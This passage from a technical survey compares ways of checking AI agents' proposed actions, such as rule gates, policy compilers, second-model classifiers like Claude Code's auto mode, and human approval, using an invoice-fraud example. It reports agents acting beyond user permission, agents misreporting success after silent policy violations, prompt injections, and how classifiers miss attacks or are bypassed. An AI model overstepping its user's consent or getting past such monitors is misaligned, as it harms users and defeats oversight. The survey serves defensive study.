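    if request.paid_so_far + proposal.amount > request.limit:
        refuse "total would exceed the user's limit"

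    # Rule 3: the invoice is unpaid
    if invoice.status != "unpaid":
        refuse "invoice is not marked unpaid"

    allow
```

Suppose the supplier record lists an account ending in 3056 for Harbour Print, but the email lists one ending in 7731. The first three proposals below arrive in order under one request. The last is a separate case in which the firm has already paid the invoice by card and recorded the payment in its accounts.

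| Proposal | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 euros to 7731 | Fails | Not reached | Not reached | Refuse |
| 4,200 euros to 3056 | Passes | Passes (total 4,200) | Passes | Allow |
| 1,300 euros to 3056 | Passes | Fails (total 5,500) | Not reached | Refuse |
| 4,200 euros to 3056, already paid by card | Passes | Passes (total 4,200) | Fails | Refuse |

Rule 1 stops the fraudulent payment even if nobody recognises the email as fraudulent. Rule 2 works even if the planner no longer has the limit, because the program keeps its own copy of the limit and a running total. Someone or something still has to turn "up to 5,000 euros in total" into the number 5,000 at the start, and a mistake in that step would affect every payment under the request.

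### Silent violations at a simulated airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates like this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The airline's tools check that a call is well formed, but they don't enforce the policy. If the agent cancels a booking that doesn't qualify, the tool reports success and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well.

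With gpt-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error. The violations included cancelling ineligible bookings, changing the number of passengers, and acting on a customer's claim without verifying it.

The researchers wrote four gates and later audited the gates' refusals. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the blocked change.

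| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify, given its fare, timing, insurance and any flights already taken | 161 | 161 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 |

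The main test ran 50 tasks five times each. A replication ran the same tasks 15 times each with new random seeds.

| Measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success, main test | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Success, replication | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs of the main test | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The replication makes it unlikely that the gain was luck. It doesn't show that the gates would help on other tasks, since the researchers wrote and tested them on the same 50 tasks. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something. Success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance.

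Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. It made no mistakes in the audit, but removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points. The audit is therefore better evidence that the cancellation gate is accurate than that it caused almost all of the improvement.

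In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Because the gate reads the booking time from the database, agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. In another task, the agent was refused repeatedly, didn't find a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also proposed forbidden changes. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. With both models, part of the gain may come from the agent learning what it did wrong from the returned reasons. Nobody tested whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

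Gates add little when the tools enforce the policy themselves. On eight retail tasks, where a forbidden call already produced an error, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, though a bug in the gates blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

### Checks that need only the action and its surroundings

The airline gates depend on a written policy, but some checks need only the proposed action and the computer it would run on. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a verifier for operating-system commands that checks whether a command's syntax is valid, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options given.

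The test set had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, covering 482 programs. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Every false alarm came from the options check, because the verifier had failed to extract some real options from the programs' help pages.

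When the verifier stopped checking one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. The number of errors caught could not have changed, because none of the invalid commands in the test used that type of option. Real agents might make such errors. Althoubi tested only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the 95.8% was measured on artificial errors.

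A second experiment compared ways of specifying where an edit belongs, using 640 edits to Python files. Edits that gave line numbers silently changed the wrong lines in 99.1% of cases when the file had since shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either found it or failed with an error. Similarly, "Pay the supplier on line 14" could pay Harbour Paint after someone inserts a line, but if the proposal includes the supplier's name, number and account, the gate can compare those details.

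Althoubi also built a tool that refuses any edit whose location is uncertain. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But when a file's contents had shifted or its spacing had changed, the tool applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a looser matching method.

Althoubi says that the verifier doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. It has no access to the model's intent, and a valid command that deletes the wrong folder would pass. Its design also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but isn't under an attacker's control. For Harbour Print, checks of this kind could confirm that an account number is well formed and that the payment tool accepts it, but both would also be true of the fraudster's account.

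### Where the rules come from

#### Written by hand

A person can take each sentence of a policy, find the fields in the records that decide it, and write the comparison. Reddy and colleagues did this for the airline, and Safin and colleagues also used a handwritten list as their independent policy. People usually know what their own policy means, but they can still write a rule badly. For example, 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were wrong. Someone also has to maintain every rule.

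#### Compiled from a policy document

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a written policy into rules. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. Because its output varies, it does this five times.
3. A program checks the candidates against the list of available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
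4. The compiler keeps the rules that won a majority across the five runs and saves each with the policy sentence it came from.

After that, no model takes part in the decisions. The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user approved. The model in step 2 only picks conditions from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and people have to write the code for those conditions first.

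The third step turned out to be necessary. On the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, it found these defects:

| Defect in the raw rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
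| Applies to every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The first defect involved the retail policy's requirement that the agent authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have started. The check removed those two tools from the rule.

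The raw rules come from five passes over the same policy, so one misreading can count several times in the table. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped rules without a majority, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate extraction with all the checks switched off. In that run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules the compiler produced couldn't work.

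A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. For example, a telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues replay new rules over old transcripts in which the agent completed its task. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in those transcripts.

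They tested the finished rules with the model Gemma 4 26B as the agent and counted violations with a separate, handwritten set of rules.

| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail changes that broke policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline task success | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail task success | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8%. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it. It doesn't seem to have completed fewer tasks as a result, though neither difference in average success is statistically reliable. The chance of solving an airline task in all three attempts rose more clearly, from 23.0% to 37.0%.

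The compiled rules did at least as well as handwritten ones. With 16 handwritten airline rules, an agent succeeded 42.8% of the time. But the compiler's mistakes are hard for outsiders to find. It turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy permits. The handwritten rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. Yu and colleagues work for Corners, a company that has not released the compiler, so others can inspect the rules but can't regenerate them.

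#### Generated for each task

An airline's policy stays the same from one customer to the next. A general assistant may summarise mail in the morning and pay bills in the afternoon, and a payment that is right for the second task would be a theft during the first. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose writing a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, works like this:

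1. A language model receives the user's request, the documentation of the tools, and context that the developer has decided to trust, such as the user's contacts and folder names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files.
2. The model writes a policy that gives, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, which arguments it may use, and why.
3. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against the policy and returns the reason with its decision.

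When Alice asked the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed it to send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at work, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade it to delete mail. A prompt injection in an email can't rewrite these rules, because the model that writes them never reads the email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

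| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 of 20 |

The test also included a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy against deletion did not prevent inappropriate forwarding, and neither did having no policy. The test was small and synthetic, with only one such planted email, so it shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

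Tsai and Bagdasarian name two limits. The policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants, and the model can't anticipate details that appear only in untrusted text. The second limit matters for payments. Yu and colleagues ran Progent, another system that generates rules for each request, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, mostly when the user asked to pay a bill without naming the account. Yu and colleagues' own compiled rule, which allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or the account had dealt with before, reduced the success rate to zero.

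A newer system handles such details with rules that refer to later results. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The policy makes the agent list the transactions first, then allows a transfer only to a sender and for an amount on that list. A Harbour Print policy could likewise require the account returned by the supplier lookup, without anyone knowing the number beforehand.

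Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent and worked out which attacks the policies would still permit. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks.

### Objections to fixed rules

#### Cases nobody foresaw

The three Harbour Print rules would allow a transfer of 2,400 euros for the 4,200-euro invoice, because none of them compares the amount with the invoice. They also don't cover a change to the supplier's bank details. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 violations that got through were of two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules.

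The usual response is to refuse any action that no rule expressly allows. The bank-details change would fail because no rule allows it. The same principle applies to the wording of each rule. "Refuse if the invoice is paid" lets a payment through when the accounts have no entry, whereas "allow only if the invoice is unpaid" stops it. Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite default for their airline gates. If a gate crashes, the action goes ahead, to avoid blocking legitimate work.

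Rules that refuse by default can still allow an unforeseen action if it looks like a permitted one. In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking tasks, Yu and colleagues' agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

It can also block a great deal of honest work. Conseca's strictest comparison policy completed no tasks at all. Yu and colleagues' rules for the other AgentDojo suites mostly refused to act on anything the user hadn't named, with these effects on ordinary tasks:

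| Type of work | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office mail and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Slack users often ask an agent to open a link that a colleague posted, or to write to a channel it has to look up. The rule can't tell these links and channels from ones an attacker planted. This is less of a problem for payments because a firm usually pays suppliers it already knows, so it makes sense for the firm to refuse unlisted payments and record changes by default without restricting searches and drafts.

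#### Rules and records go out of date

If the firm raises its spending limit or adopts a new refund policy, the old rules remain in force until someone changes them. If the firm saves the source sentence with each rule, as NOMOS does, it can at least see which rules to revisit. Recompiling is also cheap. Compiling the airline policy took 40 calls to a model that ran on the company's own computers.

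Out-of-date records are harder to deal with. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) guarantees the decisions of its deterministic gate only if the gate reads recent enough data from an authoritative source. If the bookkeeper enters card payments once a month, rule 3 will, for several weeks, allow an invoice already paid by card to be paid again.

Someone may also have tampered with the records. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could become a known counterparty by sending the user a small payment, though they didn't test this. For Harbour Print, a fourth rule could block the first payment to any changed account until someone has confirmed the change.

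#### Vague requests

Code can't check a payment against a request to pay "the important bills" because the request doesn't specify which bills are important. A model can translate such words into a rule, as in Conseca, but the rule may lose some of their meaning. For example, the policy for Alice rejects a reply to an urgent email if the reply's subject line doesn't contain "urgent". Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, which may permit harmful actions. They leave asking the user about risky actions to a separate mechanism.

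A check can combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. The gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check facts in the records and a second model to answer questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change.

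## Checking a proposal with a second model

Fixed rules can check that an account number matches the supplier record, but they can seldom verify that an action fits what the user asked for. Suppose the planner proposes replacing Harbour Print's bank details. The user didn't ask for that change if they wrote "pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices", but it is probably part of the job if they wrote "Harbour Print has changed banks, please sort out what we owe them". A rule that separated the two cases would have to cover every way of phrasing the request. A language model can compare the action with the user's words, so many systems use a second model for this part of the check.

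*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make this comparison. Each of its 50 scenarios puts one exact operation, such as a refund, in four situations. The evidence permits the operation in two of them but not in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn permission. A reviewer that always gives the same answer therefore gets half the situations wrong.

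Two of the eight reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Nemotron, another general-purpose model, let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, let through 72, presumably because a refund looks equally harmless whether or not anyone approved it. The perfect scores are encouraging, but these reviewers received the policy and the evidence of permission in a short text. In a working system, the evidence may be one ambiguous sentence in a long conversation.

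### What the reviewer reads and what it can do

A designer has to decide how much context to give the reviewer. The proposal alone is short, but it may not show whether the user wanted the action. The full conversation shows this, but it also contains the planner's justifications and any text a stranger has planted in an email. A reviewer that reads the message about Harbour Print's new account could be misled by it, as the planner was.

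Like any gate, the reviewer can judge the plan, each action, or both. If it finds a problem, it can block the action, let the work continue but warn the next agent to be careful, or send the proposal back to the planner with an objection. A mistaken objection does little harm when the planner can revise the proposal, but the system needs a rule for a planner that keeps submitting the same one.

The decision also has to be in a form that software can read. Jing and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review with findings and evidence. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden operations got through, but 58 of them were blocked only because the software couldn't read the model's answer, and only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 permitted operations went ahead and still no forbidden ones did. The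 fixed format didn't make every answer correct, though. In repeat runs with more random variation, up to six forbidden operations got through.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented reviewer of this kind in wide use. Its classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March 2026, reviews the actions that the first two tiers don't let through. Auto mode was optional at first, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

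The classifier's prompt has fixed instructions and three parts that users can edit: which places and services to trust, which actions to block, and which exceptions to allow. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in use. More than twenty block rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending data outside and switching off logs. The classifier compares an action with the block rules, then with the exceptions, then with what the user asked for. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't permit the fix.

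#### Two stages

In the first stage, the classifier answers in one word and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it objects, the model receives the same input again in a second stage, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.

An action is therefore blocked only if both stages flag it. The second stage can't catch anything the first stage missed. It can correct false blocks, but it sometimes releases a dangerous action that the first stage had stopped. Anthropic's figures show both effects.

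| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's own employees. In an overeager action, the agent pursues the user's goal by doing something the user didn't allow. Anthropic collected the 52 examples from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. With so few examples, the result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

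In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes) as consent to force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work, though the user hadn't mentioned force-pushing. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A classifier would make the same mistake with a payment if it recognised that a new bank account was risky but allowed the transfer because the user had written "pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices".

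#### Ten thousand proposals

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 proposals are harmful. Anthropic's rates for real calls and overeager actions would give these results:

| | Harmful proposals that pass | Harmless proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 3 | About 846 |
| Both stages | 8 or 9 | About 40 |

With both stages, the classifier blocks about 41 harmful proposals and 40 harmless ones, so about half of its blocks are mistakes. In the notation used earlier for the cost of checking, where p is the share of harmful proposals, r the share of those caught and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

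p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

This share depends heavily on p. If only 5 of the 10,000 proposals were harmful, the classifier would block about 4 of them and still block 40 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. Jing and colleagues warn that repeated false refusals may lead users to switch off the reviewer or grant broader permissions.

The calculation combines rates from two datasets. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work, and the 17% from actions that Anthropic selected because they were dangerous. The figure of 50 is invented. A real workload could have a different mix of harmful actions, and vaguer requests would probably raise both error rates.

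Claude Code limits the disruption from a false block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

#### Leaving out the agent's explanations

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't see the agent's justifications or any text injected into tool results. It can often judge a call without those results. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the firm's passwords to a website, the classifier can see from the tool call that the passwords are being sent, and from the user's messages that the user didn't ask for this.

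Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse on the overeager actions, possibly because the input was longer and included the agent's framing. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without the tool results, the classifier in the Harbour Print case would receive a transfer to the account ending in 7731 and no sign that the number came from an email. It might refuse because the user never mentioned that account, but the user never mentioned the correct account either. The fixed rule that compares the proposal with the supplier record handles this better.

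A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that resembles an injection. To succeed, an injected instruction has to get past the probe and mislead the agent into making a tool call that the classifier, which doesn't read the injected text, accepts.

#### Both ends of a subagent handoff

When the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, the classifier can refuse the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case it was hijacked by something it read, but can only issue a warning. Claude Code puts any warning in front of the results it passes to the main agent.

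It makes some sense to refuse at delegation but only warn when the subagent returns. Refusing prevents the work, whereas by the time the subagent returns, its actions have already run and each has gone through the usual checks. Discarding the results could also waste a lot of good work. But after a warning, the main agent's model still receives the suspect results and has to decide what to do with them.

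The return check also looks for suspicious actions, but an agent can make a false report without taking any. If the researcher in the Harbour Print chain searched the mailbox, opened an email and reported the fraudulent account number, its actions would all be ordinary, so the check would probably give no warning.

#### Later tests

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. Outside firms ran some of the tests, but Anthropic commissioned or arranged them and published the results itself.

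Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic hadn't received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate for ordinary work, because the attacks were deliberately hostile.

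Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier facts that software had looked up, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks for them, such as sending private data outside. The classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented to those actions, and misjudging consent was the usual cause of its misses.

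Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the classifier. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in Codex.

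The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August a security researcher tried an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios, and it got past auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the configuration.

An independent test by Ji and colleagues from April had already produced much worse figures. On their ambiguous requests, auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful actions, counting the file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload. A request like "tidy up our supplier records" would be closer to the ones they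 used than "Pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices, up to 5,000 euros in total", which is fairly specific.

### Other designs

Auto mode has one model judge both the danger of an action and whether the user consented to it. Other systems ask the model a narrower question or give it better evidence.

#### JevAct: code for facts, a model for the conversation

JevAct, the gate in *Think Before You Act* that combines code with a second model, uses a decision model to answer questions about the conversation. A decision model gives a probability for each of a few fixed answers and writes no text, which makes it fast and cheap to run. Before the system starts work, another model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only enquired about it. An answer counts against an action only when the decision model is about 95% sure.

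If the gate rejects a proposal, the agent receives the reason and can revise it. After two revisions, the next proposal runs without another check. This lets a customer-service conversation continue, but a gate that checks payments should block the payment at that point.

The researchers tried parts of the gate separately on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Gate | Tasks completed |
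|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Objects to every change once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and decision model | 72.0% |

Code provided most of the gain. The full gate and code alone differed by only two tasks in a single run, so the decision model may have added little or nothing. With a different agent, gpt-oss-120b, objecting to every change without any check helped as much as the full gate, so the benefit for that agent may have come from the chance to reconsider.

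On telecom support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. In the main airline tests, that share rose for four agents and fell for two.

The decision model cost less than 0.2 cents per airline task, compared with about 2 cents for GPT-4.1 as judge, and success rates were similar. Its larger weakness was that its questions came from the company's policy and didn't fully cover what the customer had asked for. As a result, 42 of the 101 incorrect changes in a labelled sample showed no violation on any question. Similarly, a payment to Harbour Print could satisfy every company rule when the user had meant a different supplier.

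#### Examples in the rules

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, November 2026) tested whether better-written rules help, using 2,643 synthetic tool calls and rules such as "permanently deletes data". Each model received the rules first as one-sentence definitions and then with examples and counterexamples added. For instance, a rule about changing a supplier's payment details might list a new account number as an example and a corrected postal address as a counterexample.

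The results for Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for the product, were:

| | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Hazards detected, new scenarios | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Harmless actions interrupted, new scenarios | 25.0% | 6.7% |

All 23 models tested this way detected more hazards with the examples, by 5.5 to 26.1 points. With definitions alone, each rule gave Jev a false alarm only 2.49% of the time, but 23 rules applied to every action, and a single false alarm was enough to interrupt the action.

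Making a gate stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks. Here both fell for most models, probably because the examples showed where the boundary was. The strongest models did about as well when Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions, so those models weren't just matching words.

Models wrote and labelled the test cases, and the labels followed the fuller version of each rule. Some of the "misses" under the short definitions may therefore have been reasonable readings of a vague sentence. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells this kind of gate. In the main tests, the models received only the tool call, so they could tell that a deletion was permanent but not whether the user had asked for it.

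#### CAPER: judging what a command did

*Shall We Approve?* describes CAPER, a system that first tries out each command in a sandbox with no network access. Software records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report for the reviewing model. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

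The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 development tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly damages files, and each has a matching version in which the tool is harmless. The first column shows the share of SABER tasks that ended in harm, and the second shows the share of hidden-damage tasks that did.

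| | SABER | Hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None possible |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own system | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they used the same agent and the same reviewing model. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so these aren't results for Anthropic's own classifier. The researchers built the second set of tasks around the problem CAPER was designed to solve, damage that the text of a command doesn't reveal, so the smaller gap on SABER is probably more typical.

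A report of the command's observed effects helped the reviewer more than the full conversation did. Without the report, showing the reviewer the full conversation rather than only the command reduced harm on the hidden-damage tasks from 44.1% to 17.6%, but raised false blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%. With only the command and the report, harm was 1.0% and there were no false blocks. When the effects were predicted by a model rather than observed, harm was low, at 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

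CAPER handles only shell commands, and undoing a command can't reverse anything that has left the sandbox. A bank transfer can't be rehearsed, so the nearest equivalent would be a report from the accounting records showing who owns the account, when its number last changed, and whether the invoice is still unpaid.

#### A plan critic that approves by default

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts a critic between the planner and the executor. The critic checks whether the plan is complete, whether the executor can carry it out, and whether the steps are in a workable order. The planner can revise the plan up to twice. The critic approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, because models asked to find faults tend to report too many.

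On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, the best team with a critic completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 80.4% for the best pair without one. The critic, GPT-5.4, was a better planner than GLM-5.1, the model whose plans it reviewed. When GPT-5.4 planned and GLM-5.1 reviewed, the score fell to 75.3%, about five points lower than when GPT-5.4 planned without a critic. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth adding only if it could have planned the task better than the planner did.

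The experiments didn't include a critic that rejects by default, so the results don't show how much approving by default contributed. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. Approving by default makes sense for judging whether a plan will work, since a weak plan may only waste time, but it would be a poor default for the last check before a payment.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

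A second model helps most when its errors are independent of the first model's, but measurements suggest that they often aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or base architecture. Errors were also more alike between accurate models, so using better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

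*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how much a panel of nine models was worth. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they amount to is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

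The same correlation can show what a second reviewer might add to auto mode. Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of harmful proposals and either can block. The chance that both miss the same one is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 17% of harmful proposals (m = 17%) and their errors are independent, both would miss 2.9% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both would miss 8.4%. Of 50 harmful proposals, about four would then get through, compared with one or two if the errors were independent and eight or nine with a single reviewer. The correlation comes from a different task and could be higher or lower for payments.

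Choosing a reviewer from another company may help, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that it doesn't guarantee independent failures. Choosing a different kind of model doesn't guarantee them either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the decision model Jev with ordinary language models as graders, and the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A gate like JevAct, which acts only on confident answers, would not filter out such errors.

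The evidence that models favour other models from their own family is mixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient towards another Claude model's failures, and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini was harsher on GPT-4o. The four judges split two against two on 27% of the conversations, so a panel needs a rule for ties. A tie on whether to approve a payment should count as a refusal.

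#### The price of another reviewer

If every reviewer has to approve, adding a reviewer can only add refusals. Jing and colleagues measured the effect on 1,215 access requests taken from public examples, 767 of them lawful. Qwen3.5-27B alone approved one forbidden request and refused ten lawful ones. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests, more than a fifth of the 767. Safeguard had made no mistakes on the written scenarios, so its good score on one set of permissions didn't carry over to another.

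#### The same false finding

Reviewers whose errors are independent can still approve the same mistake if they start from the same false information. Suppose the researcher wrongly reports that Harbour Print's account ends in 7731, and the reviewer receives that report along with the proposal. The supplier is right, the amount matches the invoice, and the account matches the report. A careful reviewer model from another company would have as much reason to approve the payment as the planner had to propose it.

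Adding reviewers who read the same report wouldn't help, because they can't detect an error they all accept. The reviewer needs information that didn't come through the researcher, such as the user's original words and the supplier record fetched by software. Both would show a problem here, since the user never mentioned a change and the record has a different account number.

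## Asking a person to approve a proposal

A person can know things that never entered the system. For example, the firm's bookkeeper may remember paying Harbour Print's invoice by card, although the accounts still list it as unpaid. The fixed rules would allow a second payment, and a second model would probably find nothing wrong with it, but the bookkeeper can stop it.

A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes stopping an action from holding an organisation accountable for it. Accountability requires a record of who authorised the action and who may question it. A bookkeeper who releases payments under their own name also has a reason to read them.

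Both benefits are lost when approving becomes a habit. If the bookkeeper clicks "allow" without reading, they won't think of the card payment, and the person named in the log won't really have decided anything. The firm may then be worse off than with no approval step, because anyone who reads the log will assume that somebody checked.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

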